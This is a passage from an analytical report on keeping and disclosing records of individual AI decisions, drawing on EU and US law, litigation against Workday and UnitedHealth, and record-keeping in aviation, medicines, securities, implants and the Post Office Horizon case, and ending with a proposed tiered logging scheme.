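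The customer may also be able to learn about the review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (C-579/21) that a man was entitled to know when and why employees of a Finnish bank had looked at his data, but not who they were, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. On that reasoning, the customer could learn that somebody opened her file at 10:29 on 14 May to assess the claim, even if the insurer withheld the officer's name.

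Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing. The insurer may therefore not have to explain the logic if an officer really assessed the claim. But if the officer only clicked "approve", the decision may still count as automated, because European data protection authorities do not accept token human involvement.

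In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what such information must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

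The insurer could give its customer that kind of explanation, for example that the model would probably have approved the claim if the invoice had been typed. But the insurer would base this on re-runs of its present system, which may differ from the one it had in May.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court said that a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access when a trade secret is at stake.

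Article 86 overlaps with the GDPR, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an essay on what the newer right adds. One addition is clear from the wording of Article 86, which covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, so a deployer cannot avoid it by pointing to a human reviewer.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law entitles rejected borrowers to the reasons for a refusal, but not to the lender's records. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. These requirements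 apply even if the lender's model is hard to explain.

The stated reasons let an applicant check facts, so someone whose letter cites a missed payment can show that there was none. But the letter is the lender's own account, and an applicant who suspects that something else affected the decision cannot check this without the underlying data. That data probably still exists, because Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months. These rules cover credit, so they would not help an American customer with a refused insurance claim.

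### Mobley v. Workday

Anyone who cannot get enough information through such rights may have to sue and ask the court to order disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. Two current American cases show how much the results can vary. No court has yet decided whether either defendant did anything wrong.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its AI discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. According to the federal court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four other plaintiffs over 40 allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were nearly always rejected without an interview. The May 2025 order let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have.

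The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests and for data on the people who had applied to its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

She held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications for legal advice, covered the tests. The plaintiffs had argued that privilege protects what people say to lawyers, not facts or computer code. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a Houston Harbaugh newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that this argument failed because Workday's lawyers had selected the data themselves in order to advise the company, and had not given the results to a regulator. Their selection could reveal their thinking, which raw applicant data would not. A lawyer's instruction to run tests would not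 have been enough to make them privileged.

Workday had also mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The plaintiffs argued that it could not advertise the tests and then hide them. Judge Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only "the mere existence of its bias testing", and only outside the lawsuit. District Judge Rita Lin let the decision stand on 24 June. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company which relies on favourable results to defend itself in court puts the privilege at risk.

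The ruling gives the insurer's handler only limited protection from disclosure. A routine annual audit is unlikely to be protected, since its main purpose is not legal advice. An ordinary log of requests and outputs probably would not be protected either. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts Mobley with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as a business document and refused to protect it.

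Whether Workday had to produce applicants' data depended on its contracts with customers. A party to an American lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law quotes Workday's standard agreement, under which the customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. The agreement allowed Workday to disclose data when the law required it, but customers could ask a court to block the disclosure. Judge Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand and therefore did not control it, even though its software processed the applications.

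The employers were the remaining source, but when the plaintiffs subpoenaed them, some replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday, as Maatman and colleagues report. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work out the problem together. An applicant could therefore be certain that a record existed and still have the employer and Workday each refer her to the other.

The plaintiffs won access to some of Workday's filings with federal employment agencies, which include figures on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools for its hiring, so the filings may show whether the company knew of differences between groups. They would not show how the software treated Mobley's applications to other companies.

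The missing records now affect the whole case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up the group of 15,000, arguing that for most of them there is "no evidence" that its AI scored or screened them. Workday says that the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and that applicants had the same experience with both. If so, applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether AI was involved.

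Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages. These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. Even if Workday is right about the evidence, the AI may still have affected these applicants, and the records that would settle the matter may be in the employers' accounts.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The second case is closer to the insurer's. Families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a tool the families say the company used to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the surviving claims in the lawsuit depend on whether it kept that promise. Optum, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, replies that nH Predict supports care and does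 not decide claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on seven groups of requests in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*

| Subject | Ordered | Refused | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims procedures | Procedures and training since 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with general medical standards; facilities that did not use the tool | Policy |
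| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who built it, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | Data, rules, source code and medical guidelines | Design |
| Finances | The purchase of naviHealth to handle such claims, and expected savings | The companies' overall value and profits | Policy |
| Investigations | Government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other AI tools | Oversight |
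| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who made care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees | Policy |
| AI Review Board | Its documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | None | Oversight |
| Notices ending coverage | Contact details of staff who decided 300 people's cases; names of those who trained staff to use the tool | The same details for everyone in the proposed class | Individual denials |

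Only the last group concerns individual denials, and it gives the plaintiffs employees' names, not records. They can ask those employees what they looked at, but the answers will depend on memory. UnitedHealth had already identified the medical directors who reviewed the named patients' claims. It objected that the full list for the class would run to thousands of people, so Judge Elkins settled on 300 cases. As with the insurer's audit sample, a patient outside the 300 would not learn who decided her case.

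These plaintiffs may still need the general documents most. Judge Elkins ordered documents going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the change. Documents showing that UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, or rewarded staff for following it, would support a claim that it broke a promise to every policyholder.

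UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' claims. The court refused because the questions in the case were too closely connected. Workday similarly argues that the court would have to examine each job separately. A company has reason to insist on individual evidence when it faces thousands of people together, but may prefer to cite its general record when it answers a single complaint.

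### Secrecy, privilege and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Publishing a supplier's claims rules may help rivals copy them and dishonest claimants get around them. But a person with one disputed refusal rarely needs the source code. Judge Elkins left it out because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims, so she did not have to decide whether it was secret. The supplier's standing instructions are a harder case because they are part of the exact input. A court, a regulator or an independent expert could read them on the customer's behalf if the supplier will not show them to her.

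Privilege has a different justification, which is that companies may test their products more honestly if their lawyers can see bad results without having to give them to an opponent. But the public may then hear only about the good results. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises tests of one of its features completed in March 2026 and presents publication as a sign of openness, while Workday keeps other bias tests confidential. Law firms now recommend Workday's approach to their clients, so more tests will probably become privileged. People who allege a pattern lose the most from this, while the customer with the burst pipe, who disputes a single refusal, loses less.

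Privacy can be a reason to disclose a record or to withhold it. The customer has a privacy right to her own data, but her file may also name a neighbour or the reviewing officer, and data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. Much of this conflict is manageable. The plaintiffs in Mobley conceded that they did not need applicants' names, and an insurer can black out a neighbour's details without hiding the model's output.

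The case for access is that people need to see how a decision was made in order to contest it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must be good enough to let people challenge a decision. American discovery rules also account for unequal access, requiring judges to consider each side's "relative access to the information". This favours the customer most when she asks for the record of her own claim, which is small, easy to identify and unavailable to her elsewhere.

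She should ask soon and in writing. If the supplier kept its log for six months, it would delete the entries for 14 May in mid-November. Her letter should give the claim number and date, list the entries she wants, and ask the insurer to stop any deletion while it looks for them. The handler should send the same instruction to the supplier that day. Deleting data can also count against whoever was supposed to keep it. CDF Labor Law warns American employers that if they fail to keep figures on a hiring tool's effects, a regulator or claimant may be allowed to infer that the effects were discriminatory.

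## Assurance in aviation, medicines, securities and medical devices

The insurer's customer has to ask quickly because the insurer and its supplier largely decide what to record about a claim and when to delete it. Companies in some older fields have much less choice. Airlines, drug manufacturers and stockbrokers need general approval to operate, and the law also requires them to keep records of each flight, batch or order.

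### Aviation

An aviation regulator issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. It separately licenses and inspects the airlines that fly the aircraft. To find out what happened on one flight, investigators need its recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and US rules require it to hold at least the last 25 hours of flying. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation and other sounds.

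For years, US cockpit voice recorders had to keep only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off. The crew landed safely about 20 minutes into the flight, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. Losses like this are the reason for a longer minimum, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set the minimum at 25 hours in its *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The rule applies to large airliners built since 16 May 2025 and, in stages from February 2027, to other new aircraft that need a voice recorder.

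The airline keeps the recorders, but it does not investigate its own accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, can take and read the recorders. After a serious accident, the airline must preserve the voice recording for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks.

Access is otherwise limited. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and the FAA may not use a voice recording to penalise the airline or crew. Injured passengers who sue can obtain the recording only if a judge decides they need it for a fair trial. These limits exist because investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, and pilots may speak less freely if anyone can demand the recording.

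Regulators can also use records of single flights to correct a general approval. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 Max in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight data from both crashes showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, and Boeing had to change the design.

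### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug and inspects the factories that make it. *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also requires the manufacturer to prepare a complete record of how it made and checked each batch. The record must name the people who performed and checked each significant step or, if a machine performed the step, the person who checked the machine's work.

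The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the manufacturer's quality unit to review and approve the batch record before the batch is released. The unit must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch is already on sale, and extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same fault.

The manufacturer also keeps a reserve sample of each batch, normally at least twice the amount needed for the required tests. If a patient falls ill, a laboratory can test tablets from the same batch instead of relying on the record.

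How long batch records must be kept depends on the product. eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements* sets a minimum of one year after the batch's expiry date, or three years after distribution for certain non-prescription drugs that have no expiry date. If a batch expires in June 2028, its record must be kept until at least June 2029. By contrast, the 90-day period for logs in the example of a bank's AI policy is not tied to how long a customer might take to complain. The regulations on batch records were still in force in August 2026.

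According to FDA's *Questions and answers current good manufacturing practice requirements*, a manufacturer may throw away the report of a routine internal audit once it has verified all the corrections, but it must keep the documents that show what it corrected, such as a change to a mixing step. Organisations often do the reverse with AI, keeping the annual audit report and deleting the logs.

FDA inspectors can demand and copy batch records. A patient has no such right under these rules but can report the batch number on the package, which is enough for the manufacturer to find the record.

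### Securities

US stockbrokers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), write procedures for supervising their staff, and limit the orders their software can send. Brokers and exchanges also report each order to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, along with any later change, cancellation or trade. The SEC required the database so that regulators could quickly get comprehensive trading data. Tracing activity across several markets had been slow and prone to error, according to the SEC. After share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

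A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows why the details of single orders matter. On 1 August 2012, its software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, which cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. Even an accurate description of the new code would not have described the software that handled orders on the eighth server.

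PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the audit trail's operating cost at more than $248 million in the 2025 budget, compared with an estimate of $55.8 million in 2016. In March 2026 the SEC approved changes that let the operators delete data older than three years and should save $50 million to $70 million a year against the 2025 budget, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

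People also object to the audit trail on privacy grounds, as well as cost, because a database of everyone's orders can be used to watch investors. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the database. In April 2026 it opened a wider review that covers privacy, civil liberties, security and cost (SEC, 2026). *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that by August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was planning to rescind the 2012 rule that created the audit trail and restructure the system. Brokers would still have to keep their own order records under separate rules, generally for three years. An AI regulator that wanted every use reported to one place would probably meet the same objections, but they are much weaker when each firm keeps its own records.

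The EU relies more on the firms' own records. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their algorithms and assess their controls every year. Those that trade at high frequency must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years and give it to the regulator on request. Trading records identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision.

Investors cannot search the regulators' data in either system. However, a US broker normally has to send its customer a written confirmation of each trade, with the price, quantity and date, so the customer has something specific to dispute.

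### PIP breast implants

In medical devices, a certificate once took the place of evidence about the product. Several hundred thousand women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. Under the EU rules of the time, PIP could not sell the implants until a private certification body, called a notified body, had approved its quality system. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

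From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from the auditors.

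French surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants, and in March 2010 government inspectors went to the factory and found the industrial silicone. The regulator stopped sales and PIP went into liquidation. In December 2013, a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

With PIP bankrupt, many women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in December 2008, argued that the auditors could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A manufacturer that buys too little approved gel for the number of implants it sells must be filling some of them with something else.

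The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case (C-219/15) in February 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court also held that these duties exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

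A French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to inspect implants.

That defence describes the job fairly, and it also explains why no woman could learn from the certificate what her implants contained. The auditors relied on documents and visits that PIP could prepare for. Similarly, a supplier of claims software could show a certification body an excellent review procedure while its live system sent out refusals unchecked.

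The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test devices. Patients with most kinds of implant must receive a card showing the implant's serial or batch number. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, so some of these requirements may change.

### The Post Office and Horizon

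PIP's customers had no evidence about their own implants. In the Post Office case, evidence about individual transactions existed, but the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining it.

The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches and had to make good any losses they caused. If Horizon calculated that a branch should have more cash than it held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and in many cases prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people with quashed convictions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026).

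#### The presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repealing the section without replacement (Christie, 2023, *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence*). Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from April 2000, just as the Post Office was introducing its Horizon computer system in branches.

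To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in a system that belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in a February debate that Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 on her son's tenth birthday, while she was eight weeks pregnant (Parallel Parliament, *Committee (2nd Day)*, 2026).

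#### What the transaction data could show

Fujitsu kept detailed logs of what happened at each branch. In 2015, a sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to enter a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. The log contained all four entries. Her account was wrong even though Horizon handled millions of other transactions correctly.

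In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In many of those cases, the court found no sign that the Post Office had obtained the detailed logs before prosecuting. The Post Office had treated the shortfall that Horizon reported as proof that money was missing.

The logs needed testing too. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, and some changes could appear to be the sub-postmaster's own. Confirming that a log was complete and unaltered would have required checking it against something outside Horizon, such as the bank's records or the bag of cash.

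In 2019 more than 500 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to a civil trial, where it had to defend Horizon's reliability in detail. The barrister Paul Marshall writes in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice* that the judge compared the Post Office's position to a belief that the Earth is flat.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* links the report to the need for reform and adds that a fault in the court service's software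 caused evidence to disappear or seem lost.

Missing entries can be as dangerous as false ones. In the February debate that Parallel Parliament published, Baroness Kidron described a case against nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Wales. Prosecutors accused them of falsifying patient records because a computer held no readings to match their notes. The trial collapsed when it emerged that a visiting engineer had removed the data. An empty access log could mislead the insurer's handler in the same way.

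Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office initially said it held no information on Capture. By March 2026 one conviction had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

#### Reform

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. A year later, with the law still unchanged, a group of peers tried to change it through the Victims and Courts Bill. They first proposed restoring section 69, then a milder version under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew both proposals. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot understood that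 the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

Successive governments have objected that nearly all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so requiring proof of reliability would cause long delays. On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, repeated this concern about requiring proof in every case, but approved some changes for ministers to discuss with the peers (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). The changes concern systems that combine what people enter with what the computer produces. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), signed on 29 June, did not include them.

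Delay is a reasonable worry for text messages and till receipts that nobody disputes, but a less persuasive reason to keep the presumption for disputed ones. Lord Arbuthnot quoted a letter in which the minister acknowledged that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability, and Arbuthnot observed that their criminal courts still function. Probable Futures, a university research project, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex systems that work with probabilities. A language model that assesses claims would presumably fall under the strictest level.

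The ministry has also argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the scandal. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Disclosure would have helped many defendants more than a change in the burden of proof. But the presumption also made those failures easier, since a prosecutor who does not have to show that a system worked has little reason to look for faults. Baroness Kidron asked the minister in March how a person can contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it.

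American judges have considered a related rule for machine-generated evidence, including AI output. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to such evidence when nobody offers an expert to explain it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal in May 2026 and postponed a decision, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

### How far the comparison holds

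| Field | General assurance | Record of one event or item | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | Type certificate; airline licence and inspections | Flight data and cockpit sound | The airline: the last 25 hours, or two hours of sound on many older aircraft; longer after an accident | The NTSB; courts in limited cases |
| Medicines (US) | Drug approval; factory inspections | Batch record and reserve sample | The manufacturer: usually one year after the expiry date | The FDA |
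| Securities (US) | Registration and supervision | Every order, in the Consolidated Audit Trail | A central database: three years since the 2026 change | The SEC and the industry's own regulators |
| Securities (EU) | Tests and a yearly self-assessment | Every order by a high-frequency firm | The firm: five years | The national regulator |
| Implants (EU) | Certificates for the quality system and, for high-risk implants, the design | Serial or batch number | The patient, on a card; hospitals also record high-risk implants | The patient has it already |

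These comparisons only partly hold for AI. An aircraft flies within limits its designers specified, and a factory makes the same tablet from the same ingredients thousands of times. The insurer's model has to handle whatever customers send, so its test results are a less reliable guide to how it will handle the next claim than a type certificate is to how an aircraft will perform on its next flight. General assurance is therefore weaker for AI, which makes the record of each use more valuable.

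Good records are also weaker evidence about an AI output than about a medicine. If a manufacturer has shown that its process reliably makes good tablets, and the batch record shows that staff followed the process, the tablets are probably good. But the insurer's software can carry out every step as designed and still refuse a valid claim.

The causes of an AI output are also harder to find. Investigators of the 737 Max crashes could trace a false sensor reading to a software command and then to the movement of the tail, but even a complete record of a language model's input and output may not explain why it gave that output. A laboratory can also retest a reserve sample of a drug, whereas running the model again may give a different answer. For this reason, draft EU rules on drug manufacturing, published in July 2025, would keep generative AI out of critical steps and accept only models that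 give the same output for the same input.

The number of AI outputs is less of an obstacle to keeping records of each one than it seems. AI systems answer far more requests than there are flights or batches of medicine, but the Consolidated Audit Trail takes in hundreds of billions of events on a trading day. Its 2025 budget works out to a few dollars per million events. The insurer has only 200,000 claims a year. If the papers and output for each claim took five megabytes, a year's records would total one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the records secure and private would cost more than storing them.

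The insurer could adopt several of these practices at little expense. It could print a reference number on every refusal letter, as manufacturers print batch numbers on medicines, so that a customer can ask for the record of that particular use of the model. It could note the model version with each refusal, as EU trading firms identify their algorithms. Software could check that the record is complete before the letter goes out, and the insurer could base the record's deletion date on how long customers have to complain.

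The duty to investigate other batches also transfers well. If the handler finds that the faulty update cut off page 12 of this customer's papers, the insurer should look for other claims processed with the same configuration, whether or not those customers have complained.

Independent investigation is harder to copy. No body like the NTSB would take the insurer's logs after it wrongly refused a claim, so the customer depends on a court, regulator or ombudsman that may know little about the system. The insurer can still avoid the Post Office's mistake. If it relies on its software against a customer, it should produce the record of her claim and evidence that the software was working that day, rather than expect her to prove a fault in a system she cannot examine.

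## Choosing which uses need their own record

The insurer can produce the record of a disputed claim only if it decided to keep one before anybody complained. Few organisations will want a complete record of every use of AI, because such records cost money and contain a lot about customers and staff. They can decide what to keep for each kind of use by asking four questions:

1. How serious is the harm if the output is wrong, and can anyone undo it?
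2. Might somebody contest the output?
3. Could someone check the output later without a record?
4. Do failures occur one at a time, or can one cause spoil many outputs?

The insurer can still pay a claim it wrongly refused, although the customer may have spent six months in a damp house by then. If an AI agent sends money to a fraudster, the insurer may never get it back.

The second question matters because a complaint is about one particular output. If the insurer kept full records of a random 1% of refusals, about 99 in every 100 complainants would have no full record of their own refusal.

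Some outputs leave enough evidence to be checked later. If software sends a letter to the wrong department, the letter is still on file and anyone can see where it should have gone. This check can show whether the output was right, but not whether a person reviewed it at the time.

On the fourth question, suppose a tool drafts 1,000 letters a day and someone reads a random ten. If an update removes the last paragraph from every letter, the reader will notice that day. If the tool instead invents a figure in one letter out of every 1,000, the reader will see a faulty letter about once every 100 days and miss the other 99%. A small sample therefore catches shared failures quickly but misses most isolated ones. Shared failures can still harm many people at once, which should count in the answer to the first question.

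### Three levels of record

| Level | What the organisation keeps | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate monitoring | Daily counts of outputs, corrections and complaints for each model version | Harm is slight, disputes are unlikely, and people can see mistakes for themselves |
| Sampled record | A short entry for every use, and the full contents of a random sample | Harm is slight and disputes are unlikely, but nobody could check the output later without a record |
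| Full record with independent corroboration | The full contents of every use, and a second log that a separate system writes | Harm is serious or hard to undo, or somebody may contest an output that nobody could otherwise check |

If a use seems to fall between two levels, the organisation can choose based on the likely pattern of failures. A sample is enough for faults that affect many outputs, provided the short entries include the time and model version so that the organisation can find the other affected outputs. If isolated mistakes matter, the use needs the full record.

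The legal minimum is a poor guide to how much detail a log needs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act bases the required detail on what is useful for overseeing a system, so a lawful log may not settle one person's case. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers, including whether their logs hold only metadata or the full contents, and whether times, model versions and processing stages are enough to reconstruct each event. Those details usually would not be enough for a rejected applicant, because they show when a model handled her CV but not what text it received.

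Solozobov (2026) proposes a similar scheme in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, estimating 200 to 500 bytes for a lightweight record, 2 to 5 kilobytes for a "sampled" one and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. Even the lightweight record must include whether a person overrode the output. Every record also includes its level, so a later reader can tell a deliberately short entry from one that has lost data.

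Solozobov's proposal uses "sampled" in an unusual sense, to mean that an organisation keeps the longer record when a decision crosses a threshold the organisation has set, such as high risk or low confidence. This directs attention to doubtful cases, but if the insurer's model misread an invoice and reported high confidence, the decision might not cross any threshold. A random sample would include some of those cases, so it makes sense to use both methods.

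*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) uses criteria close to the first question to decide how much human approval an action needs. An AI agent can look things up without approval, but an analyst must countersign actions of medium impact, and a named person must approve and justify actions that are severe or hard to reverse. The system logs the reason for each action's level, which is worth copying. However, the main agent assigns the level, so it could misjudge an action and carry it out without the approval it needs. An organisation would do better to set the level for each kind of use in advance.

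Brandes offers a useful test for how much explanation a record needs. If nothing about a decision was unsettled, an ordinary event log is enough. For example, if the insurer refuses a claim because the contract ended a year before the damage, the two dates explain the refusal. But somebody has to write down why a leak looks gradual if that is the reason for refusing.

### Five uses

| Use | Harm | Contested? | Later check without a record? | Failures | Level |
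|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing insurance claims | Serious for some customers | Often | No | Isolated and shared | Full |
| An agent that pays out money | Hard to undo | Sometimes | Partly, from bank statements | Isolated and shared | Full |
| A website assistant that explains how to send documents | Slight | Rarely | No | Mostly shared | Sampled |
| Sorting incoming post | A short delay | Rarely | Yes, the letter is on file | Mostly shared | Aggregate |
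| A staff drafting tool | Slight | Rarely | Yes, the final text is on file | Mostly isolated | Aggregate |

The bank statement is the independent record of the payment agent's payments, because the insurer does not write it. It shows that money left the account but not why, so the insurer still needs its own record of the decision.

The levels apply to uses, not products. If officers use the drafting tool to write refusal letters, the drafts belong in the full record of the refusal. If the website assistant starts telling customers whether their contract covers hail, the insurer should keep those conversations in full, because a customer may rely on a wrong answer.

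### What the insurer's plan would cost

The figures below are assumptions for illustration. Suppose the insurer keeps a full record of all 200,000 claims a year, including those it pays, because a customer who alleges unequal treatment needs approved claims for comparison. If it saves the text the model received but not images of the pages, each record might take 0.5 megabytes, for a total of 100 gigabytes a year. Shaw's tests suggest that writing a year's entries would take about an hour.

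Suppose also that a second officer re-examines a random 1% of the year's 40,000 refusals. At 15 minutes each, these 400 take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for the original review. If 3% of refusals are wrong, the second officer should find about 12 errors, which may be enough to notice a common cause. But even if the officer found none, there could still be about 300 wrong refusals in the year.

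These figures leave out other costs that may be larger. The insurer has to build and test the recording software, protect the stored bank details and medical letters from theft, and answer customers who ask for their data. If all 1,256 customers who disputed a refusal in the earlier example asked for their records, and blacking out other people's details took half an hour per customer, the work would take 628 hours, more than six times as long as the re-examination. A lawsuit can also require the insurer to stop deleting relevant records, a duty known as a legal hold. If the suit concerned one contract exclusion, the insurer might have to keep the records of every refusal under it for years.

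### Surveillance and staff who shape the record

A log that shows whether an officer opened a customer's papers also shows how the officer spends their working time. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. They recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. Forty-seven said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some respondents described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 were concerned that their organisation might reuse the data for other purposes.

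However, of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. For example, some said that employees had become more careful with customers' details.

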